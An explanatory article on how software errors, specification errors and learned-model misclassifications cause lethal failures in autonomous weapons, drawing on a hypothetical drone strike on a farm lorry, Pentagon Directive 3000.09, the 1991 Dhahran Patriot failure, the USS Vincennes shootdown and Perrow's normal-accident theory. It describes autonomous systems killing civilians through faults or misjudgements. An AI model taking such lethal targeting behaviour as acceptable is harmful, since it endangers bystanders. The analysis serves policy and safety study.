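# Malfunction or unexplained action: software error in autonomous weapons

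## What a malfunction is, and what an unexplained action is

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple ones are decades old. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and in February 2025 Russia deployed a newer drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Software chooses the targets in all such weapons, and it can go wrong or do something that only looks wrong. When an autonomous weapon kills somebody, commanders, engineers and courts need to know which happened, and much of the argument over such weapons is about whether they can find out.

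In a hypothetical case, an army unit launches a loitering drone, which circles an area until it finds a target, over a farming district from which the enemy has been firing rockets. Its instructions are to destroy mobile rocket launchers and any vehicle working with them. Three hours later, the drone dives into a flatbed farm lorry loaded with irrigation pipe, killing the driver. At least four different sequences of events could have led to this strike.

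Suppose a programmer made a mistake in the tracking code. The drone keeps a numbered record of every vehicle it follows, and the code sometimes gives an old number to a new vehicle before deleting the old record. An hour earlier, the drone had found a real launcher. The launcher drove into a barn, the lorry came into view, and the code gave the lorry the launcher's number along with its label, "target".

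Or suppose the code has no errors, but a staff officer wrote a bad rule. Under the rule, any vehicle longer than eight metres that stops within 300 metres of a firing point in the ten minutes after a launch counts as a target. The driver had stopped there to retie his load, and the drone applied the rule exactly as written.

Perhaps there was no such rule, and a learned model (software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from programmers' rules) sorted vehicles by their appearance. From above, at dusk, a bundle of pipes on a flatbed looks much like a row of launch tubes. The model wrongly gave the lorry a high score.

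In the remaining history, a learned model had radio and motion data as well as pictures. For a week, the lorry had stopped a few minutes before each salvo, and the stops had coincided with radio bursts too short for any analyst to notice, so the model's score for the lorry rose. The inference was sound, and the driver was in fact passing firing data to the rocket crews. But the fire destroyed his radio, so anyone who now looks at the wreck sees only a farm lorry.

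In each version, a villager in the next field would see a drone turn and dive, and a lorry burn. The drone's video would also look the same. Even a bare log might be identical, since the last entry before the dive is always the word "target" beside the lorry's number.

### The terms

A fault is a defect in code, data, hardware or design that can lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system does not do what people meant it to do. A fault can remain in a system for years without causing harm. The recycled track number was a fault from the day the programmer wrote it, even on flights when no two vehicles traded places.

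Malfunction is a narrower term. A system malfunctions when it departs from its specification while running. The specification is the written or implied statement of what the system is supposed to do. In a specification error, the system does what people told it to do, but they told it the wrong thing. The officer's rule about long vehicles is a specification error. The drone was working as specified, so repairing it would not have saved the driver.

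An unexplained action is one whose grounds humans cannot reconstruct. The term describes what humans know about the action, not how well the machine performed, so it can overlap with the other terms. Both a malfunction and a correct decision may stay unexplained for ever.

| Cause of the strike | Is there a fault? | Did the drone depart from its specification? | Can people reconstruct the grounds? |
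|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled track number | Yes, in the code | Yes, a malfunction | Yes, given the code and a full log |
| Bad rule about long vehicles | Yes, in the design | No, a specification error | Yes |
| Pipes mistaken for launch tubes | Possibly none that anyone can point to | Depends on which specification | In part, at best |
| Sound inference from unnoticed signals | No | No | No, an unexplained action |

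The misclassified lorry is the hard case in the table. If the drone's specification is "attack only launchers and vehicles working with them", the strike is plainly a malfunction. But the engineers' own requirement is probably closer to "identify launchers correctly in at least 95 per cent of test images". A model that meets this requirement will still mistake some lorries for launchers. On this reading nothing malfunctioned, and if anyone made an error, it was the person who accepted 95 per cent. Both readings are reasonable, so two engineers could agree on every fact about the strike and still disagree about whether the drone malfunctioned.

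### The Pentagon's definitions

Official vocabulary cuts things up differently. The American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which contains definitions as well as rules for testing and approval. In the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a failure is "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability of the system to perform "as intended or designed". A list of possible causes follows. It covers:

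- human error, and faulty interaction between people and the machine;
- malfunctions, software coding errors and degraded communications;
- enemy cyber-attacks, and infiltration of the industrial supply chain;
- jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and other enemy countermeasures;
- situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated.

The department's "failure" is much broader than malfunction in the sense used above, since malfunctions and coding errors are only two entries in its list. The words "intended or designed" also cover the officer's bad rule, because the drone then performed as designed but not as its commanders intended. Read literally, "perceived" makes even the sound inference a failure if the people in charge believe that the drone killed an innocent farmer.

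The list has no entry for a learned model that misjudges an ordinary scene. The closest entry is the unanticipated situation, but a lorry carrying pipes through farmland is an ordinary sight. The gap may be partly because the wording is old. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department had carried the list over from the directive's 2012 version. The department did leave the list open-ended, so a misclassification can still count as a failure.

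The directive also uses the term unintended engagement, which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition depends on what people intended, regardless of the cause. If the driver was an innocent farmer, his death is an unintended engagement whether a programmer, an officer or a learned model caused it. The department takes minimising failures to mean reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible, since an army could do that by never firing.

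A test of intention works only where the intention is definite. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt down single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander intended those strikes, and therefore whether they count as unintended engagements. The article leaves open whether the drones should have the authority to do this.

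These definitions date from 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and no press report of a new text has surfaced since. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest publicly known version, but it is unclear whether it is still in force.

### Who writes the software

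A drone's software has many authors. A defence ministry signs a contract with a prime contractor, the firm responsible for the complete drone. The prime contractor writes some of the code and buys the rest, perhaps the camera and its image processing from one subcontractor and the autopilot from another. The subcontractors build on libraries, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as decoding video, and the people who wrote those libraries may never have heard of the drone.

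A learned model also needs training data from exercises, earlier flights or satellite pictures, and people to label each image "launcher", "lorry" or "bus". Before a flight, staff officers load a mission file containing the search area, the permitted targets and the places to avoid. The operator then chooses settings, such as the minimum score for an attack. Updates to any of this continue for as long as the weapon is in service.

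The driver's death could have originated at any stage. A labeller who had never seen irrigation pipe could have tagged a few dozen loaded flatbeds as launchers. An operator, annoyed that a real launcher had escaped the day before, could have lowered the attack threshold from 0.95 to 0.85. Or a subcontractor could have installed a new version of the video library that sharpens edges slightly more, which shifts every score the model produces even though the model itself is unchanged. After that update, each component might still pass its own tests.

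Nobody in this chain knows the whole system. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney argued in a 2008 report on military robots that because teams write large programs, no single programmer knows all of one, and so none can predict with certainty what it will do. More diligence helps only partly, because the number of ways in which parts can affect each other grows faster than the number of parts. A drone with 40 software components has 780 pairs (40 times 39, divided by two), and changing one component means reconsidering 39 of them. Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse, since a subcontractor may deliver a component that the buyer can run but not read.

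Recent Pentagon policy is likely to lengthen the list of authors. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* covers an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under it, the department's developers must look first to existing software, open-source code and commercial products before they build anything new. They may use AI-written code, but must treat it as unverified input and remain accountable for it, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, much like the parts list that already accompanies much government software. Such a record would help to trace a bad library or dataset. It would be less useful in a case like the sharpened video, where every part was sound and the problem came from how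 they were combined.

People may know even less about a system after it is delivered. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once deployed. The sample is small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the officials surveyed were responsible for building these systems.

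The clearest current example of divided authorship is the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril builds for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to have such aircraft fly alongside piloted fighters. Anduril has its own autonomy software, Lattice, and Shield AI makes a rival product, Hivemind. According to Anduril, as reported in Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*, the jet has flown with both on board, completing tests under one and then switching to the other before landing.

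In Dayton Daily News' *The Air Force has selected the brain for its Ohio-built autonomous fighter*, the Air Force says it wants to separate mission software from any particular airframe, so that any vendor's algorithms can run on any aircraft that follows a common government design standard. A third firm, RTX Collins, supplies software for a different jet in the programme, General Atomics' YFQ-42. When Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026, the test included changes to the mission in mid-flight, as Taylor (2026) reported in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*. By November, Hivemind was flying the programme's aircraft in formation and through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

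The Air Force calls this flight testing semi-autonomous, and none of these accounts mentions an accident. But an odd turn by such a jet could be hard to explain, because the same airframe could be running one company's software and, half an hour later, another's. Engineers from each company could speak only for their own product, and someone would also have to examine the handover between the two. However, a common standard with clean boundaries helps engineers isolate a problem. If the odd turn follows the software from one airframe to another, the airframe is probably not the cause.

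Some of the relevant software may not be on the aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the programs that combine sensor feeds, pick targets and decide when to strike should count as a weapon system in their own right, wherever they run. In the lorry case, the word "target" might have come from a server two hundred kilometres away, and the drone's makers would then have had no part in choosing the lorry.

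### Written rules and learned models

The officer's rule about long vehicles fits in one sentence. Anyone can read it, see that it will include farm lorries, and ask for an exception. If the drone strikes because of that rule, an engineer can identify the line of code responsible.

A learned model has no such line. Its makers start with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. They run a labelled picture through the formula, compare the answer with the label, and adjust the weights slightly to make the answer less wrong. They repeat this with many thousands of pictures. In symbols, if *f(x, w)* is the answer for picture *x* with weights *w*, and *y* is the correct label, training is a search for the *w* that makes the average gap between *f(x, w)* and *y* as small as possible over the training pictures. Nobody writes down what a launch tube looks like.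 However well the finished model works, no single weight in it stands for "tube" or "farm".

The officer can therefore fix the written rule by amending it, while engineers fix the model by adding pictures of lorries carrying pipe and training it again. Retraining can change all the weights, including those behind answers that used to be right.

It also changes what a fault is. A learned model can have familiar faults, such as that batch of mislabelled flatbeds. But it may also misjudge the lorry when every label and every line of code is correct, because the weights that perform best on average still perform badly on some pictures. There may be no defect to find when the model makes this kind of error.

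It is hard to guess where the model will be wrong. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weapons built on such models from older rule-based ones largely for this reason. It describes brittleness, a rapid drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways that a person would think irrelevant. In one scenario, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, engineers train a model on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. Their adjustments after each round of testing gradually fit the model to the test site, so it does worse in the tropics despite having trained on tropical pictures. These scenarios are illustrations, not reports of particular strikes, though brittleness is well documented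 in civilian AI.

Real weapons can combine the two kinds of software. The lorry drone might use a learned model to produce a score and a written rule to compare that score with a threshold. An engineer could then fully explain the last step (the score was 0.96 and the threshold was 0.95) but very little about why the model produced 0.96.

### Predictability and understandability

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can say why it did it. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, discusses both together as qualities people want from military AI, but a system can have either without the other.

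A learned model can be predictable without being understandable. For example, engineers might test a model on one type of launcher a thousand times, in daylight, over the terrain where the army means to use it, and it might find the launcher 998 times. Anyone could then reasonably predict what it will do on the next clear morning, but the engineers could only guess what in the picture produces the high score.

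A swarm of thirty drones might run on two simple written rules: fly to the nearest target that no other drone has claimed, and announce the claim by radio. Nobody can predict the swarm's behaviour in detail, such as which drone will hit which truck, because a gust of wind or a radio message that arrives a few milliseconds late changes which drone claims which target, and that changes every later claim. The swarm is still understandable, because an engineer can use the logs afterwards to explain each choice completely.

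A commander deciding whether to launch mostly needs to predict what the drone will do. The driver's family and a court need someone to explain why the drone targeted his lorry, which they cannot learn from a success rate of 998 in 1,000.

Informed people disagree about how much of this should worry anyone, and four views recur. Some hold that errors can be traced and engineered out, as they have been in other dangerous machines. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think that some failures are inevitable in complex weapons however careful the makers are. A third group says that no army should use a weapon that nobody can explain. A fourth answers that results matter more than explanations, so a drone that kills fewer bystanders than human gunners do is worth using even if its workings remain obscure. These groups disagree about whether surprising behaviour can be classed as error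 at all, what an investigation can establish after a strike has destroyed the target, and who is responsible for the deaths.

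## The view that errors can be traced and engineered out

This is the most hopeful of the four views, and engineers ordinarily work from it. On this view, a weapon goes wrong because of a specific defect, such as a faulty line of code, a bad rule, a confusing screen or a requirement that nobody wrote down. Investigators can find the defect if they have the software and a record of its inputs. Engineers can then correct it, test the correction and send it to every weapon of the same type, which should make the same accident much less likely.

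The way software behaves supports this argument. An ordinary program given the same inputs in the same state produces the same output, so engineers can replay a failure repeatedly on a test bench. Corrections also spread better than human experience does, because every copy of a corrected program behaves the same way. An army that wants all its gunners to learn from one gunner's mistake has to train each of them, and some will forget.

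People who hold this view claim that most errors are ones that someone could have caught, and that catching them is worth the effort, though they need not claim that accidents will stop.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, which consists of a radar, a control computer and launchers for shooting down aircraft and missiles, was guarding the nearby air base but never fired. This was a failure to act, unlike the drone's wrong action in the lorry case, but few fatal software errors have such a clear explanation. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the details.

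When the Patriot's radar picks up an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where a Scud should appear next. It then defines an area around that point, called the range gate, and discards everything outside it. If an object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile.

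To place the gate, the computer needed the time in seconds. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers (32, 33, 34), so the software had to convert the count. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. In that system the digits of one tenth never end, like those of one third in decimals. The Patriot's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the remaining digits and lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

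Alpha Battery, which guarded the air base, had been running for over 100 hours. At ten ticks a second, a clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so an error of 0.000000095 seconds per tick adds up to about 0.34 seconds.

The distance the gate moved is the target's speed multiplied by the clock error. GAO's table gives 687 metres after 100 hours, when the clock error was 0.3433 seconds, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. But elsewhere in its report, GAO gives the Scud's speed as about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour, which is only 1,676 metres a second. At that speed, the gate would have moved about 575 metres. GAO does not state the speed it used for the table.

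| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift of the gate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 | 250 |

The discrepancy does not affect the outcome. The percentages in the last column come from Israeli data, which showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The error grows in proportion to running time, so the shift reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud from that point on. After 100 hours, the shift was five times as large as at 20 hours.

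The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared one might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users that very long run times could shift the gate. It did not define "very long" because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

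The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape carrying the correction arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

Even without the tape, an order to restart the Patriot at Dhahran every eight hours would probably have kept the Scud inside the range gate. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero. In the Israeli data, the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Simple arithmetic gives a 50 per cent shift at 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work out the safe limit.

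On the technical side, Dhahran is a nearly ideal case for people who hold this view. Engineers found the fault, explained it exactly and wrote a correction within five days. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by running the system for long periods. However, neither the correction nor a usable warning reached the battery in time.

The fault had also been fairly harmless in the Patriot's intended role. Its designers expected it to operate in Europe, stay in one place for only a few hours and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. Even after eight hours, the clock error would misplace such an aircraft by only about 18 metres. The Army then put the batteries in fixed positions, left them running and used them against much faster targets.

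### Requirements written without the users

The Patriot's engineers did not know how soldiers were operating it. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) builds a theory of military software accidents around gaps of this kind. Most scholars of these accidents start their analysis when a weapon reaches the troops, but Ding starts years or decades earlier, when officials and contractors write the requirements. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

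American military software has typically followed the waterfall model. Officials specify what the system must do, then the contractor designs, builds, tests and delivers it, one stage after another. The people who will operate it have little say until testing, by which time changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Contractors who know this process well have little reason to give it up, and Ding adds that many procurement officials began their careers with it.

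Ding describes three ways this process can lead to an accident. The first is a bad interface. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that, he recalled, an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel.

Developers can also miss a vulnerability because they do not know how soldiers will use the system, which is how Ding explains the failure at Dhahran. Ding says the correction was delayed because specialists doubted that anyone would run a battery for so long and gave it low priority, while Army officials told GAO that wartime transport took time to arrange. Both factors may have contributed.

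Finally, users may report a hazard that everyone accepts is real, but only after it is too late to rework the design. Ding's example is the Patriot's known trouble telling friend from foe, which contributed to its shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

His account of the USS Vincennes shows how software can meet its requirements and still fail its users. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American warship in the Strait of Hormuz mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correct altitude data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

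The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, during combat. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pushed for an indicator in the 1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of the system, and he remembers screaming at his boss about the indicator. According to Jaffe, RCA sent its requirements document to the Navy for review, and the Navy returned for one meeting that lasted a few hours.

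Nobody had made the indicator a requirement, so Aegis could meet every requirement without one. A system like Aegis can pass verification, which checks that the system matches its specification, but fail validation, which checks that the specification matches what users need.

Better trials might have revealed the problem. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO published a review of Aegis testing based on interviews done before the accident, so hindsight is unlikely to have shaped its findings. The auditors criticised tests on land without live missiles, and noted that the version tested differed from the one in service. Crews could also guess roughly when and from where the test threats would come.

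The reuse of a track number in the hypothetical lorry case may have a real precedent in the Vincennes incident. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically moved the airliner to a track number entered by another ship, the USS Sides. It then gave the airliner's old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on a plane that really was descending.

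Some accounts call this a freak occurrence, but Ding argues that a system that automatically reassigns track numbers should alert the operator. This seems right, because a designer can foresee that operators might confuse track numbers without foreseeing which aircraft will be involved. However, the reconstruction is unproven, and the crew may instead have misread falling range as falling altitude.

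The Navy's investigation mostly blamed human error under stress. Ding points out that the 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. This shows what the investigators focused on, but it does not prove that a different display would have saved the airliner. Some of the crew had little experience using Aegis under pressure, and one officer reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes.

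After the USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy initially blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly. Investigators later found problems with the navigation software, and the Navy's own review acknowledged that designers tend to add automation without considering operators trained on older equipment. The initial report of flawless performance is accurate only if software that works as programmed cannot be said to fail.

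Ding's fourth case is the 2021 airlift from Kabul, in which the Air Force used software from Kessel Run, its experiment with more iterative development, in which programmers release early versions, watch people use them and revise. Ding concludes that this approach can reduce safety risks. The case is weak evidence about weapons, though, because evacuation-planning software does not choose targets, and a single success cannot establish an accident rate.

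Ding's accident cases are similarly limited as evidence. Most American military software was developed through the waterfall process, so almost any accident he chose would have involved waterfall software. He partly guards against this by looking for known hazards that more training would not have removed, and he finds several. These are good evidence that poor requirements contribute to accidents, but measuring how many accidents a better process would prevent would require accident rates from projects using each process.

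Other scholars put more hope in the people who run the machines. They study "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of the Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records with hazardous technology. These organisations defer to experienced operators and study their own failures. Ding objects that even the best crew can only work with what its display shows. The two approaches are compatible, and a more inquisitive Army might have asked how long a Patriot system could run before it failed to track a Scud missile.

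### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons rely on this same faith in testing. Besides its definitions, Directive 3000.09, formally the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains a procedure for catching errors before a weapon reaches the troops. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo verification and validation of its hardware and software, as well as realistic testing. Together with training and doctrine, these measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

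- work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input;
- be robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures.

The department's 2012 version used "ensure" where the new one uses "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

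The department also addresses some of the problems Ding describes. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give them clear feedback on the system's status. Testing must continue when engineers change the weapon after its first operational tests, and officials must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. If later changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment take the weapon outside its original approval, it needs both approvals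 again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised systems that intercept missiles and other equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery set to intercept missiles over an air base appears to be exempt. It would still have to pass the tests, but the three officials would not have had to review its move from Europe to Saudi Arabia. For weapons that do need review, officials may waive either or both stages "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

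Such a regime would have caught the Dhahran fault only if its tests ran long enough. Running a battery for four days against simulated Scuds would have revealed the fault, but running one for an afternoon, which was close to the use the designers had in mind, would not.

The quality of the work also depends on staff. In the October 2026 survey covered by KJZZ, officials on four of ten military AI projects told the auditors that their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The division that helps teach those principles was authorized to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February.

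### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which set the 90-day deadline, also calls for an annual review of the directive. The memorandum gives the Pentagon two aims that may conflict. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also rigorously test, evaluate, validate and verify AI systems. Intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for such tests.

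A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether anyone had properly analysed those risks, given the deadline (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). After an accident, the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in allied countries, so an enemy would have reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. One of his six questions was whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. Gallego accepts that testing and review work, but objects that the department might do too little of both.

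There was still no public report of a new directive by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule for a new drone command that should begin operating by October 2027, but none of the milestones it reports concerns the directive. This lack of news is weak evidence that no new directive exists, because the Pentagon does not announce every revision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, and that Bloomberg News revealed the changes in June. That doctrine states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

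The department is speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September memo that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers are to grant interim permission while the paperwork continues. This avoids pointless duplication, but it relies on someone recognising a material change when one occurs. At Dhahran, crews had stopped switching the battery off, and officials in Alabama assumed that they were still doing so.

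The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software is also relevant to tracing errors, because it makes developers accountable for code written by AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that AI-written code must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. Reviewers must look for logical errors and subtle bugs before adding the code to a program. The instruction covers the department's software generally and could help catch a rounding error like the Patriot's.

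It would help less with a missing requirement, because an AI system that wrote perfect code from RCA's requirements would also have left out the climb indicator. The usual excuse for leaving a known hazard in place is that the programming costs too much, and that excuse may weaken if a contractor can rebuild a display cheaply in a day. The Navy would still need to test the new display with real crews, which would remain slow.

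### Tracing without a specification

Investigators trace an error by comparing what a system did with what it should have done, and working back to the point where the two first differ. At Dhahran they could make this comparison at every step. The correct time after 100 hours was 360,000 seconds, the computer recorded 359,999.6567, and anyone could check the conversion that lost the other 0.3433 seconds.

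The Vincennes is a harder case for this view because the system's requirements did not include showing the crew whether an aircraft was climbing. Once somebody points out that need, engineers can add an indicator and test it. The view therefore still holds for specification errors, as long as people can eventually state what they should have asked for.

Tracing and removing an error is harder when a learned model mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes. People can say that the vehicle was a farm lorry, but they cannot specify the right value for each of the millions of weights that produced the score of 0.96, as they could specify the correct time for a clock. Retraining on more pictures of pipes helps, but it only lowers the error rate.

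The Pentagon's requirements are uneven. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. For AI, the task is to turn broad ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability, into requirements that can be tested. The directive's central demand is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but Just Security points out that this standard has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. This may be sensible policy, but testers need a more definite standard to determine whether a weapon fails.

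Engineers can avoid part of the problem by writing explicit limits for a learned model. They might forbid a drone to attack outside a set area, after a set time or within 500 metres of a hospital. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, and investigators can check whether it did. The department's demand that a weapon break off when it cannot finish within the intended time and area is one such limit. These limits would keep the lorry drone out of the next valley, but they would not protect a driver who was inside the permitted area at the permitted time.

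They also don't help investigators when the model has detected something people have missed. Suppose the driver really was passing firing data to the rocket crews. The investigators see a burnt farm lorry, conclude that "target" was the wrong label and send the case back for retraining. The engineers then train the model to disregard the radio bursts that had produced the correct label.

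## The view that some failures are inevitable in complex weapons

The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran was a single defect, which engineers corrected. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow studied accidents that do not come from a single defect. He argued that in certain kinds of system, small, ordinary faults will eventually combine into a disaster, however good the designers and operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be very rare.

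People who apply this idea to weapons argue that no amount of testing will catch every failure, and that an army has to decide whether it can accept the failures that remain. They do not oppose testing itself.

### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory rests on two conditions. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see directly. It is tightly coupled when trouble in one part spreads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

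The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, which Scharre retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the indicator light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

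Either condition alone is manageable. A large building site is full of surprises, but the foreman can usually stop work while people sort them out. A dam can give way in minutes, but engineers can list the few ways it might fail and guard against each. When a system meets both conditions, designers cannot guard against a combination of failures nobody has thought of, and operators cannot work out what is happening before the damage spreads. If dangerous combinations exist and the system runs for long enough, one of them will occur.

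Testing cannot rule out all of these failures. The drone with 40 software components has 780 pairs of components, 9,880 groups of three, and over a trillion possible groups of any size. At one test a second, trying every group once would take about 35,000 years. Most groups are harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones are not. Extra safety devices are only a partial answer because they add parts that can also fail, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did when it stuck.

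Perrow also argues, in Ding's summary in *Machine Failing*, that tightly coupled systems need central control, because a small mishap can grow faster than people can consult each other. Complex systems, he argues, need local control, because only the people next to the machine understand it well enough to improvise. An organisation whose system is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore sometimes have the wrong kind of control for the problem it faces.

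The theory does not provide an accident rate, and Scharre acknowledges that nobody can predict one accurately in advance. A general deciding whether to field a weapon is therefore warned of accidents without knowing how often to expect them.

### From power plants to weapons

Scharre begins his argument that weapons meet Perrow's conditions with the amount of code in them. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's code down to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers.

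Code that works correctly in tests can also fail in a situation that nobody tested. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. In war, opponents also look for such gaps, a problem that power plant staff rarely face.

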